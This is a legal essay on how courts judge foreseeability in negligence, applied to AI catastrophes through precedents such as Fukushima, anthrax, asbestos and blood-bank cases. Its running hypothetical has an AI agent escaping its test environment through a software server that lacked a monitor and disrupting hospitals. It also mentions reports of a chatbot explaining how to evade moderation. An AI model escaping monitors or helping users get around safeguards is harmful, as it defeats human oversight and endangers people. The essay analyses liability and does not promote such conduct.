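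In 2012 the same judge described the events in much more detail. The leaseholder of a smaller building, Tower 7, had sued United Airlines over the attack on One World Trade Center. Two of the hijackers had passed a checkpoint in Portland, Maine, flown to Boston, passed another airline's screening and boarded that airline's plane. The first tower then collapsed, followed by Tower 7. According to JURIST's *Federal judge grants summary judgment against 9/11 negligence claim* (2012), Hellerstein listed all these events and held that they were outside United's "range of apprehension", so United owed the leaseholder no duty.

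The result is defensible because the plane was not United's and another airline had screened the hijackers last. But the list of steps proves little by itself, since Hellerstein could have written a similar list for the crashes he had called foreseeable in 2003. In the test-escape case, the families would cite his 2003 ruling to support describing the harm broadly, and the developer would cite the 2012 ruling to support describing it in detail.

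### Fukushima and a disputed prediction

The warnings before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident were more uncertain than those given to the Port Authority, whose advisers had at least agreed on how an attack might happen. Japanese courts have disagreed about the Fukushima warnings. None of the resulting cases was a common-law negligence suit. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable to victims without fault. Foreseeability therefore mattered mainly in claims against the state for poor regulation and in a shareholder suit accusing former directors of the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), of breaching their duty of care to the company.

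In July 2002 a Japanese government body for earthquake research estimated a 20 percent chance that a magnitude 8 class tsunami earthquake would strike somewhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast within 30 years. No such earthquake was on record off Fukushima, but the researchers thought one could happen anywhere along the trench. They later rated their confidence in this part of the assessment as fairly low. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the assessment to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. Sakae Muto, a TEPCO executive, asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further, and the company built no new defences in the meantime. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the site, and three reactors melted down.

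In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, then roughly $95 billion. The judges considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action, and found that making the buildings and key equipment rooms watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025. It ruled that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami in the relevant sense, because the assessment was too uncertain to oblige them to shut down the plant until new defences were ready. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. In a separate criminal case, which required a higher standard of proof, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two of the executives in March 2025.

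Both courts considered the same assessment and the same estimate, but different precautions. A moderately reliable prediction can justify waterproofing some rooms without justifying the closure of a power station. Bird's elastic standard in *Isaacs* works in the same way. A defendant therefore has an interest in arguing that only a drastic measure would have worked.

The claims against the state failed on causation. In June 2022 the Supreme Court held that even if regulators had ordered defences based on the 2008 estimate, the much larger tsunami of 2011 would probably have caused the same accident. It did not decide whether the tsunami was foreseeable. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court followed this approach in a suit by 221 evacuees. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total but dismissed the claim against the state, according to the Xinhua report *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*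 (张, 2026).

### Warnings and the cost of acting on them

Where there was no precedent, the warnings that carried most weight told the defendant how the harm could happen and what to do about it. The Homeland Security notice mentioned theatres but recommended no particular action to their owners, and the Aurora jury never heard about it. The Port Authority's advisers identified the car park, the kind of vehicle and the remedy. They did not identify the victims, and the courts did not expect them to. The security engineer's message in the test-escape case is close to this standard because it named the server, the danger of escape and the monitor. A bigger weakness is that it does not mention danger to human life.

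The source of a warning affects how easily a defendant can deny knowing about it. A company can say that it overlooked a government circular or a scientific article, and the court must then decide what it should have known, which is the main question in cases about new diseases from industrial products. The company will find it harder to deny knowing about a report from its own staff or from consultants it hired. An internal warning is still not conclusive. A company that assessed the warning, had real reasons to doubt it and recorded them has a much better defence than one that agreed with it and did nothing. The test-escape developer would have a stronger defence if its head of research had replied explaining why an escape was improbable.

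A court expects less certainty about a danger when the precaution costs less. The monitor would have been a small expense compared with 61 deaths, and the developer could still have run its test. If the families argued instead that the developer should never have built such a capable model, they would face the problem that defeated TEPCO's shareholders in the High Court, and would need much firmer evidence of danger. The developer might answer that its staff raise hundreds of concerns a year and that fixing them all would cost far more than one monitor. That answer is reasonable if the developer can show that it ranked the concerns and dealt with the worst first.

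Claimants have nevertheless done badly after unprecedented catastrophes. No court in these cases made a lasting award on the ground that the defendant should have foreseen the first disaster of its kind. The victims of the 1993 bombing came closest, but those who had not settled lost because the defendant had an immunity that AI companies do not ordinarily have. The Aurora victims lost in federal court because a human killer had planned the attack. The families in the test-escape case would face neither obstacle, and they would have a written warning, which neither the householder in *Blyth* nor the victims in San Ysidro had.

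## Catastrophes caused by someone who misuses the system

If a terrorist had used the test-escape developer's model to make a virus, the developer could admit it was careless and still argue that the terrorist alone was responsible, much as Cinemark argued about the Aurora gunman. The argument fails when the crime was one of the dangers the defendant should have guarded against, but courts disagree about when that is so.

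### When a crime breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Judges once applied the idea readily, because they thought each injury had a single "final" cause. In an example from Goldberg and Zipursky's *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009), a train driver carelessly fails to sound the horn before a crossing, and a careless motorist then pushes someone's stopped car into the train's path. Under the old approach, only the motorist would be liable, even if the horn would have saved the person in the car.

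The *Restatement (Third)* abandons that approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits or combines with someone else's misconduct, as when a man hands his car keys to a drunk friend. Under section 34, the first wrongdoer is liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful, the same test as in section 29. The jury can divide the damages among the wrongdoers, as a jury did between the Port Authority and the 1993 bombers.

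These sections treat a deliberate crime like any other event. If a defective car stalls on a railway line and a malicious train driver chooses to run it over, the carmaker escapes liability only because such malice is as unexpected as a sinkhole opening under the car. A Colorado appeal court likewise held that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm fell within the foreseeable risks (reasoning summarised in Colorado Supreme Court, 2024).

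Goldberg and Zipursky think the *Restatement* misstates the law. Courts generally say that nobody has a duty to stop one stranger from harming another, but section 37 keeps that rule only for people who did nothing to create the risk. They argue that the *Restatement*, taken literally, could make a person liable for co-signing a car loan for a friend prone to road rage, or make a fertiliser manufacturer liable to bombing victims if it knew that terrorists could turn its product into a bomb. Courts have rejected liability in both situations. The fertiliser example matters more for AI because a general-purpose model, like fertiliser, has mostly lawful users.

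### Fertiliser, anthrax and handguns

In April 1995 a bomb made with ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser and mining companies use for blasting, destroyed a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. One of the bombers had bought the ammonium nitrate under a false name from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. Victims sued the manufacturer, ICI, alleging that it had sold an explosive grade labelled as fertiliser and had left out an additive that would have prevented detonation. They also alleged that ICI employees had heard a speaker at a trade symposium in the early 1970s describe how somebody could drive a 20-ton lorry load into a town.

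Chief Judge David Russell dismissed the claims in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996). In Oklahoma, a crime breaks the chain of causation if it was independent of the defendant's carelessness, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell thought selling fertiliser did not invite anyone to bomb a building. He accepted that ICI could have foreseen somebody in the United States trying to make a bomb from ammonium nitrate, but this was not enough. The usual customer for fertiliser at a Kansas cooperative is a farmer, and ICI had no reason to suspect these buyers. He added that ICI would have had much more reason to expect a bombing if it had sold the chemical as an explosive around New York or Washington.

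The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit reached the same result in 1998, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*. The Port Authority sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing of its building, but in 1999 another appeals court held in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* that the makers owed it no duty and had not proximately caused the bombing.

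The leading case on the other side arose from the anthrax letters of 2001. Robert Stevens died after inhaling anthrax that someone mailed to his workplace in Florida. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that poor security had let someone take the anthrax from one of their laboratories. She also alleged that samples had gone missing from the army's laboratory as early as 1992. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and could not control an unidentified criminal.

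In *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held by four votes to one that a laboratory handling "ultrahazardous" materials owes the public reasonable care to prevent their theft and release. The majority reasoned that the laboratories had chosen to work with the material, so weak security was part of their own dangerous activity rather than a failure to help others. It also reasoned that a greater risk called for greater care, especially as victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves. The majority treated the difficulty of measuring the risk as a reason to let the claim proceed, whereas an AI developer would want a court to draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty about AI.

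The ruling covers only duty. The judges assumed the allegations were true and left breach and proximate cause for later. Justice Charles Wells, dissenting, thought strict liability should govern such materials, but only in favour of people the laboratory should have recognised as likely to be harmed. A Florida appeal court later relied on the decision in *Herndon v. Shands Teaching Hospital and Clinics, Inc*, where a nurse had used drugs stolen from a hospital to murder Michelle Herndon. A dissenting judge objected that the majority came close to imposing strict liability, and that a hospital does not owe the whole public protection from crime.

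In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), victims of gun violence and their relatives argued that handgun makers had flooded states with weak gun laws, knowing that traffickers would carry the surplus to New York. A jury awarded about $4 million to Stephen Fox, whom a friend had shot, and to his mother. Because nobody ever found the gun, the trial judge divided the liability by national market share, and one company with 0.23 percent of the market owed $9,000.

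The New York Court of Appeals held that the gun makers owed no duty, because foreseeability sets the scope of an existing duty but does not create one. The possible claimants included thousands of shooting victims, and each gun passed through a distributor, a shop and often several later owners or a thief. The plaintiffs also had not shown that different marketing would probably have prevented their injuries. The court left open the possibility that a maker could be liable if it knew or had reason to know that particular distributors were regularly supplying traffickers. In 2013 the New York Appellate Division allowed a shooting victim's negligence claim against a company in the gun supply chain to go forward.

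Control accounts for much of the difference between these cases. In *Stevens*, the dangerous material was allegedly still in the laboratories' care when somebody took it, whereas ICI and the gun makers had already sold theirs. But control is not enough. Russell relied on *Henry v. Merck* (1989), in which an employee stole sulfuric acid from the employer and used it as a weapon, and the victim lost the case. The employee had shown no criminal tendencies, and there was no evidence that thieves usually stole acid or attacked people with it, an argument that no laboratory could make about anthrax.

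Whether the defendant could have taken a useful precaution explains *Hamilton* better than it explains *Gaines-Tabb*. The Oklahoma City victims proposed a specific precaution, the additive, but lost because the judge thought the bombing too extraordinary to foresee. A court that followed sections 19 and 34 might well have let a jury hear the case.

### A pathogen made with a model's help

Suppose a man with no training in biology asks a commercial chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. It helps him, and thousands die. The model ran on the developer's own servers, so the developer could have refused his requests, watched for suspicious patterns or closed his account. In that respect the developer resembles the laboratory more than the fertiliser maker. But the model gave him only information, and he still had to obtain materials and do the laboratory work himself.

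The families would also need to show that he would have failed without the model. The developer would answer, as the gun makers did, that the plaintiffs cannot separate the model's contribution from existing dangers, such as textbooks and search engines. Experiments on how much models help are therefore evidence on both causation and foreseeability.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. If a mid-2025 model helped an untrained attacker, its developer could cite the trial as good evidence that the risk was small, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models gave no help. The trial is weaker evidence for other defendants, because it did not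 test trained biologists and models have improved greatly since then. A developer that released a model in late 2026 could not reasonably rely on the trial alone.

Developers, however, plan for such misuse in their own safety rules. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 the company judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

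A company that places its model above a threshold for known weapons would have difficulty persuading a jury that an attack with such a weapon was unforeseeable. It could say that it applied the threshold as a precaution, without being sure that the model would help an attacker. That argument concerns only the likelihood of an attack, which matters less when the possible harm is immense, as Lippman reasoned about the World Trade Center. If an attacker made a novel weapon, a documented finding that the model was below the higher threshold would help the developer, provided the tests were sound. The victims' families would reply that the harm was death from a deliberately spread disease, whether or not the germ was new, so the dispute would again depend on how the court described the harm.

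van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from AI experts, together with the companies' own acknowledgements, will tend to make serious misuse foreseeable. They add that states may still differ, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings. In Florida the families could rely on *Stevens* for duty. In New York they would have to get past *Hamilton*, and their best argument would be that the developer dealt with the attacker directly while the gun makers did not. An Oklahoma judge might ask whether the developer had reason to suspect this particular user. A record of his requests could supply what the Oklahoma City victims lacked.

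### Stolen weights and published weights

Suppose a criminal steals the test-escape developer's model by copying its weights and uses it to shut down the same hospitals. The case would closely resemble *Stevens*, because the developer had custody of something dangerous and failed to secure it. After the theft, the developer could no longer refuse a request or close an account, and the hospitals' patients could do nothing to protect themselves.

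The developer would argue that weights differ from anthrax because they hurt nobody until someone runs the model and directs it at a target. It would also argue that it guarded the weights mainly against commercial rivals, so the deaths fail the section 29 test. The families would need evidence that a competent developer would also have feared what a thief might do with the model. Tests showing that the model could break into computers would be strong evidence.

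Earlier thefts or attempted thefts would also help plaintiffs, as the missing samples helped Stevens's widow. In an Alaska case, thieves who had stolen explosives from a storage site set off the rest to hide their crime. According to LexPlug's *Yukon Equipment, Inc. v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co*, the court held that this did not break the chain of causation, partly because thieves had broken in before. The claim was for strict liability, so the court did not decide what a careful owner would have done. In a negligence case, the developer could still win by showing that its security was reasonable and that only an exceptionally capable attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, could have defeated it.

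Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. This is closer to selling fertiliser, because the developer deliberately gives up control and most people who download the model have lawful uses for it. The attacker may be several steps removed from the developer, using a version that strangers have altered. *Gaines-Tabb* and *Hamilton* would both support the developer's defence.

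The comparison is imperfect because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied, whereas ICI could change its next batch of fertiliser. The developer's useful precautions come before release, when it can test the model for dangerous abilities, check how easily someone can strip out its safeguards, and keep the most dangerous versions private. If its own tests showed that the model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, it would know far more about the danger than ICI knew about its customers in Kansas. The developer would still have a serious policy argument, because withholding a model from everyone would deprive lawful users of its benefits, much as the judges in *Hamilton* worried that the proposed restrictions would block many lawful sales.

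### Suits over users' violence

The first cases to test these arguments concern shootings. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, injured dozens and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees had discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it. In April 2026 families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families accuse the company of negligence and of giving her a dangerously defective product. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that company leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police.

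Thirty more Tumbler Ridge suits followed, bringing the number of consumer-harm suits against OpenAI to over 50 by early September (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Later that month, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Less heavily redacted versions of the motions became public on December 7. OpenAI argues that the law did not require it to alert the police, and that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty, recognized in *Tarasoff*, to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person.

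This answers one part of the case better than the other. Failing to call the police looks like a failure to help strangers, which ordinarily creates no liability without a special relationship. But supplying a model that helps someone plan an attack is the company's own conduct, which sections 19 and 37 would treat as creating a risk. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar instructions for evading the company's moderation and making a 3D-printed gun.

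OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company counts more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. These numbers are good evidence of care, but they also help the plaintiffs, because so many refusals mean the system had repeatedly identified her requests as dangerous. The company adds that after an update in autumn 2025 she complained about the new model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent. A jury might conclude from this that the chatbot contributed little to the attack.

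The widow of a man who died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Martin's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026), state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where he would find the most victims and which gun and ammunition to use. Mealey's' *Widow Alleges ChatGPT Encouraged Florida State Shooting* (2026) reports her claim that the conversations would have alerted any reasonable person to his plan. She alleges that OpenAI either ignored the signs or never built a system able to detect them. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence. Florida's attorney general is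 conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a third kind of allegation, in which the chatbot helped create the motive. According to the suit, ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him and avoid punishment. If a jury believed this, the company would struggle to argue that her crime was independent of its product, because even under the Oklahoma test a crime is not independent if the defendant's conduct invited it.

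By early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on whether violence by a chatbot's user was foreseeable to the developer. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Corley had decided that most of the chat logs should be public, but that does not settle duty or causation. The Florida case may produce a clearer answer on duty, because the court would have to consider *Stevens* if it applies Florida law. The widow would argue that OpenAI owed a duty because it created a general risk of violence, even if it did not know this gunman's plan. OpenAI could reply that *Stevens* was about a lethal germ, and that a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people for ordinary purposes is very different.

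## What a developer ought to have known

OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what a gunman planned does not fully answer a negligence claim, because a defendant is also responsible for dangers it should have known about. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court defined this "constructive knowledge" as what a defendant should have known from information that was reasonably available or obtainable and that would have prompted a prudent person to act. Proving that nobody at a company had thought of the danger is therefore a weak defense. Judges worked out most of the rules in toxic tort cases, in which people sue over illnesses from substances such as asbestos and often have to prove what a company could have known decades earlier.

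### An expert's knowledge and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of the day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other men believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors told him he had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the next year they found mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. He died before his suit against the manufacturers came to trial, and his widow took his place as plaintiff.

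In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), Judge John Minor Wisdom of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and other southern states, upheld an award of about $79,000 to Borel's widow. Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer must at least keep up with scientific discoveries about its product, and courts presume that it knows them. It must also test the product, and the more dangerous the product may be, the more research it must do. It cannot rely on others to raise the alarm. The award was for strict liability, but Wisdom noted that sellers had to warn only of dangers they could reasonably foresee, and he equated this with the standard of care in negligence.

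The manufacturers had access to extensive medical research on asbestos. A British doctor described a case of asbestosis in 1924, and by the mid-1930s doctors universally accepted that the dust was dangerous, though most of the early research was on textile workers. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the men had done the job for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear, so the survey was unlikely to detect it. In 1965 the physician I. J. Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in over 90 percent of those with more than forty years in the trade. During Borel's career no manufacturer had tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it.

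If manufacturers only had to read the literature, they could have relied on the 1945 survey for twenty years. An expert would have noticed that most of the men surveyed had not worked long enough to fall ill, and a manufacturer with a duty to test would have had to examine men who had worked that long.

### Dangers nobody knew about

In October 1947 Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley had minor operations on the same day at a hospital in Chesterfield, England, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. Their spinal anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant. The judges accepted that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist knew that ampoules could crack and had inspected these, but doctors did not then know about invisible cracks. A textbook first warned of them in 1951.

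The Court of Appeal rejected the men's claims in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Lord Justice Denning refused to look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", although he thought the same mistake would be negligent in 1954. The hospital could have prevented the accident cheaply by dyeing the phenol so that a leak would show, but it had no reason to do so until somebody discovered the danger.

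English judges later applied similar reasoning to a claim that did not depend on carelessness. For years, until 1976, workers at a tannery near Cambridge spilled small amounts of a degreasing solvent, which soaked through the floor into the chalk below and reached a drinking-water borehole 1.3 miles away. In 1983 the water company found that the water exceeded a new legal limit, and it had to switch to another source. It sued under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which makes landowners liable for the escape of something dangerous even if they took all due care.

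In *Cambridge Water Co v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords ruled for the tannery. Lord Goff held that even under *Rylands*, defendants are liable only for types of harm they could have foreseen. When the spills happened, a reasonable supervisor at the tannery would have expected, at worst, that someone might be overcome by fumes. In England, therefore, this form of strict liability would not help the victims of a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

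The judges asked what a tannery supervisor, rather than a chemist, would have foreseen. The tannery used the solvent but did not make it. A court would likewise expect less knowledge from a clinic that uses an AI agent than from the company that trained it.

### Whether hindsight should count

A company that raises a state-of-the-art defence argues that nobody could have discovered the danger with the best scientific and technical knowledge available when it acted. Asbestos manufacturers tried this in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). They said that until the 1960s American doctors had thought asbestos dangerous only to workers in textile mills, who breathed much more of the dust than shipyard workers did. The judges assumed that this was true but still struck out the defence. The claim was for strict liability, and they reasoned that a product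 without a needed warning was unsafe whether or not anyone could have known of the danger.

Justice Morris Pashman thought it fairer for manufacturers and their customers to share the cost, through insurance and higher prices, than for the sick workers to bear it alone. The manufacturers objected that nobody can price a danger nobody knows about, so insurance premiums would rise for every industry. Pashman saw some truth in this but did not think the result would be bad.

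Pashman also argued that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so a company should not benefit from its own failure to do that research. A jury would have to decide how much the industry should have spent and what the research would have found, and he doubted that juries could do this.

Two years later the same court retreated in *Feldman*, a case about an antibiotic maker that had not warned doctors the drug could stain children's teeth. Justice Sidney Schreiber held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about, because a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". The court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. A federal district judge in New Jersey later concluded that asbestos manufacturers still could not use the defence (*In re Asbestos Litigation*, 1986).

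Schreiber did give plaintiffs one advantage in strict liability cases over missing warnings. The manufacturer must prove that the information was not reasonably available, because it has the expertise and has often done the testing. In a negligence case, the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant should have known.

Most other states also require actual or constructive knowledge. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician who fell ill after working around asbestos at a California shipyard argued that a manufacturer's knowledge was irrelevant to strict liability. The California Supreme Court disagreed and limited the duty to warn to risks that were known, or knowable with the best scientific knowledge generally recognised at the time. It later applied the same rule to prescription drugs.

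Panelli thought strict liability would still be tougher on companies than negligence in one situation. If a company's own tests contradicted other scientists' findings and it reasonably decided not to warn, it might win a negligence case but would lose under strict liability, because the danger was known to science. Justice Mosk, who disagreed with much of the ruling, thought the two kinds of claim were often much the same in practice.

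In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court stopped presuming that sellers knew every risk of their products. According to Casebriefs' *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corporation*, a manufacturer in the state need not warn of risks that were unforeseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. It must still have an expert's knowledge and warn of risks it discovers later. Some plaintiffs have lost cases because of the change. The law firm Nutter reports that the town of Westport lost a warranty claim against Monsanto in 2017 because it had not shown that the health risks of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, were known.

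Pashman's argument about research applies more strongly to frontier AI than to asbestos. Anyone could study insulation workers, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. Courts can deal with this without *Beshada*, because a duty to test makes a developer responsible for the dangers that reasonable research would have found, even if it did no research, but not for others. A jury would still have to decide how much research was reasonable, though it would usually be looking back over months or a few years instead of decades.

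### Acting while scientists disagree

On August 23, 1984, William Snyder had heart surgery at a New Jersey hospital and caught HIV from a transfusion. Blood banks had no direct test for the virus until the following year. Snyder sued several defendants, including the American Association of Blood Banks, which had never handled the blood but set the standards its members followed. The director of the local blood centre called those standards "basically the Bible". A jury found the association negligent for not recommending a substitute test, and it had to pay $405,000, or 30 percent of the damages. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to one in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996).

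The evidence that blood could transmit AIDS had built up over two years. In July 1982 the Centers for Disease Control reported AIDS in three haemophiliacs who had used a clotting product made from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. In December it described a baby who had become ill after transfusions, one of them from a donor who later developed AIDS. By January 4, 1983, when the agency's AIDS researchers held an emergency meeting in Atlanta with blood banks and other groups, they knew of six cases linked to transfusions.

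The researchers wanted blood banks to ask donors whether they belonged to a high-risk group, take fuller medical histories and test the blood for signs common among people with AIDS. They thought the most promising sign was an antibody to hepatitis B, which was present in 88 percent of the gay men with AIDS in a CDC study and in all the patients who injected drugs. They also expected to find it in about 5 percent of healthy men outside the high-risk groups.

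The association's representatives were unconvinced that blood could transmit AIDS, and objected that the measures would cost too much and exclude too many donors. Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, testified that he had pounded on the table and asked how many deaths it would take before they acted. Nine days after the meeting, the association and two other blood organisations publicly called the link "still unproven". They recommended the medical histories but opposed routine testing and direct questions about donors' sexuality.

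In private, the association was more worried. Joseph Bove, who chaired its committee on diseases spread by transfusion, had written in December 1982 that his "current best guess" was that AIDS was caused by an infectious agent that blood could carry. In January he wrote that the most the association could do was "buy time", and that it should not act in a way that the public or legal authorities would take as agreement that blood spread AIDS. But his view was not settled, and in March he called the evidence unconvincing.

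Justice Stewart Pollock, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that the association owed no duty while the evidence was inconclusive, holding that a duty depends on "the foreseeability, not the conclusiveness, of harm". A medical article in early 1984 had put the risk at only about one reported case per 100,000 recipients a year. But nearly all patients who had had AIDS for more than three years died, and the number of known transfusion cases had risen from six to thirty-eight during 1983. Pollock wrote that the association was not liable merely for taking the wrong side in a scientific debate. But at some point, he wrote, the participants know enough to act responsibly, and a professional body cannot "unreasonably prolong the debate".

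Justice Marie Garibaldi, dissenting, accused the majority of judging in hindsight. No federal or state agency had required the hepatitis test, nor had any other country. The official in charge of federal health policy had written in June 1983 that experts generally considered the test unsatisfactory. Opponents feared that it would exclude half a million healthy donors, and that people at high risk would give blood just to learn their results. Garibaldi agreed that the association owed patients a duty, but because the association was doing much of a regulator's work, she would have held it liable only for acting in bad faith.

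Her evidence is stronger on breach than on foreseeability. Most of the objections she listed were to the test, and someone could think the test was bad and still accept that blood probably carried AIDS. The regulators' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the association advised them and, according to some of the plaintiffs' witnesses, brought about the federal decision. The jury could reasonably have gone either way on the test. Some blood banks, including Stanford University's in 1983, had already adopted substitute tests. Bove's memos made the defence much harder, because the association was publicly stressing doubts that its own expert did not fully share.

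Frontier AI developers advise the governments that regulate them, so a court might not treat a regulator's silence about a danger as independent evidence that the danger was remote. An industry body that writes safety standards for AI developers could also become a defendant, as the blood banks' association did, although that association had unusual power over its members because it inspected and accredited them.

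### From suspicion to established fact

Between 1960 and 1963 Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, repeatedly gave her the antibiotic Declomycin, and her teeth came in grey. A researcher had reported in 1956 that tetracyclines, the drug family that includes Declomycin, collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another had found dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken very large doses. The manufacturer proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines in November 1962, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin itself. Declomycin did not carry the warning until December 1963, after eight doctors had complained.

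Before a danger is known, a company has to test its product and follow the research, but courts do not blame it for a danger that this work would not have revealed. Once it has reason to suspect a danger, it must investigate. Feldman's expert thought the company should have begun investigating the drug's effect on teeth in 1956, after the mouse study. A company may also have to act on a suspicion before anyone has proved it, especially if the precaution is cheap. The New Jersey Supreme Court cited an FDA policy that requires drug labels to warn of a possible hazard once there is significant medical evidence, even without definitive studies. It found that by November 1962 the manufacturer had much more than a suspicion and should already have been warning doctors.

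When experts disagree about a danger, a company may side with those who doubt it, as long as it has examined the evidence and has honest reasons. It does not have to adopt every precaution the other side proposes. The Tokyo High Court, for example, did not expect TEPCO's executives to shut down a nuclear plant because of a disputed forecast. But a jury can ask which measures were worth taking in case the other side was right. Once a danger is established, doubts about the details no longer excuse a company for doing nothing.

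How far the evidence has progressed depends on how the court describes the danger. The asbestos manufacturers in *Beshada* accepted that the dust was known to harm textile workers but said the harm to insulation workers was unknown. Declomycin's maker could say the studies concerned other tetracyclines. Both had evidence of a closely related danger, which at least gave them reason to investigate. Evidence about one AI model can likewise give a developer reason to test the next, even if nobody has yet seen the newer one misbehave.

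### A developer that leads its field

A frontier AI developer usually knows more about its own model than anyone else does. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a person with unusual skill or knowledge must act with the care of a reasonable person who has it. The test-escape developer therefore cannot rely on published research alone if its own records contain more evidence of the risk. It had watched its agents misuse the software server in January, and it had to take that into account even if no journal had described an agent escaping through such a server.

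A developer's duty to test is also heavier than that of most manufacturers, because the developer decides whether anyone else can examine the model. Good results count for little if the test could not have revealed the danger, as with a survey of men who had not worked long enough to fall ill. How much testing is enough is harder to say, because Judge Wisdom's standard, that research should match the danger, does not give a jury a specific threshold.

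Other developers' habits do not settle what a developer ought to have known, since a common practice can still be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was held liable for not carrying a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one. It also describes research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima. If AI developers all avoided tests that might produce unwelcome results, none of them could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

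There are limits to what even an expert has to know. A court could fairly expect a developer to read the safety reports its rivals publish, but not to know their unpublished results. A developer may also trust its own careful tests over outside warnings, as Panelli accepted in *Anderson*. That would not help the test-escape developer, because its own January test had pointed towards an escape.

The expert standard helps the families most with the weakest part of their case, the danger to life. Although nobody at the company had mentioned patients, a court could treat the company as knowing what a competent security specialist knows, including that computer attacks have disrupted hospitals.

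The developer would rely on *Roe*, because the flaw in the software server was as invisible as the cracks in the ampoules. But doctors in 1947 did not know that invisible cracks existed, whereas security specialists assume that most software contains flaws nobody has found.

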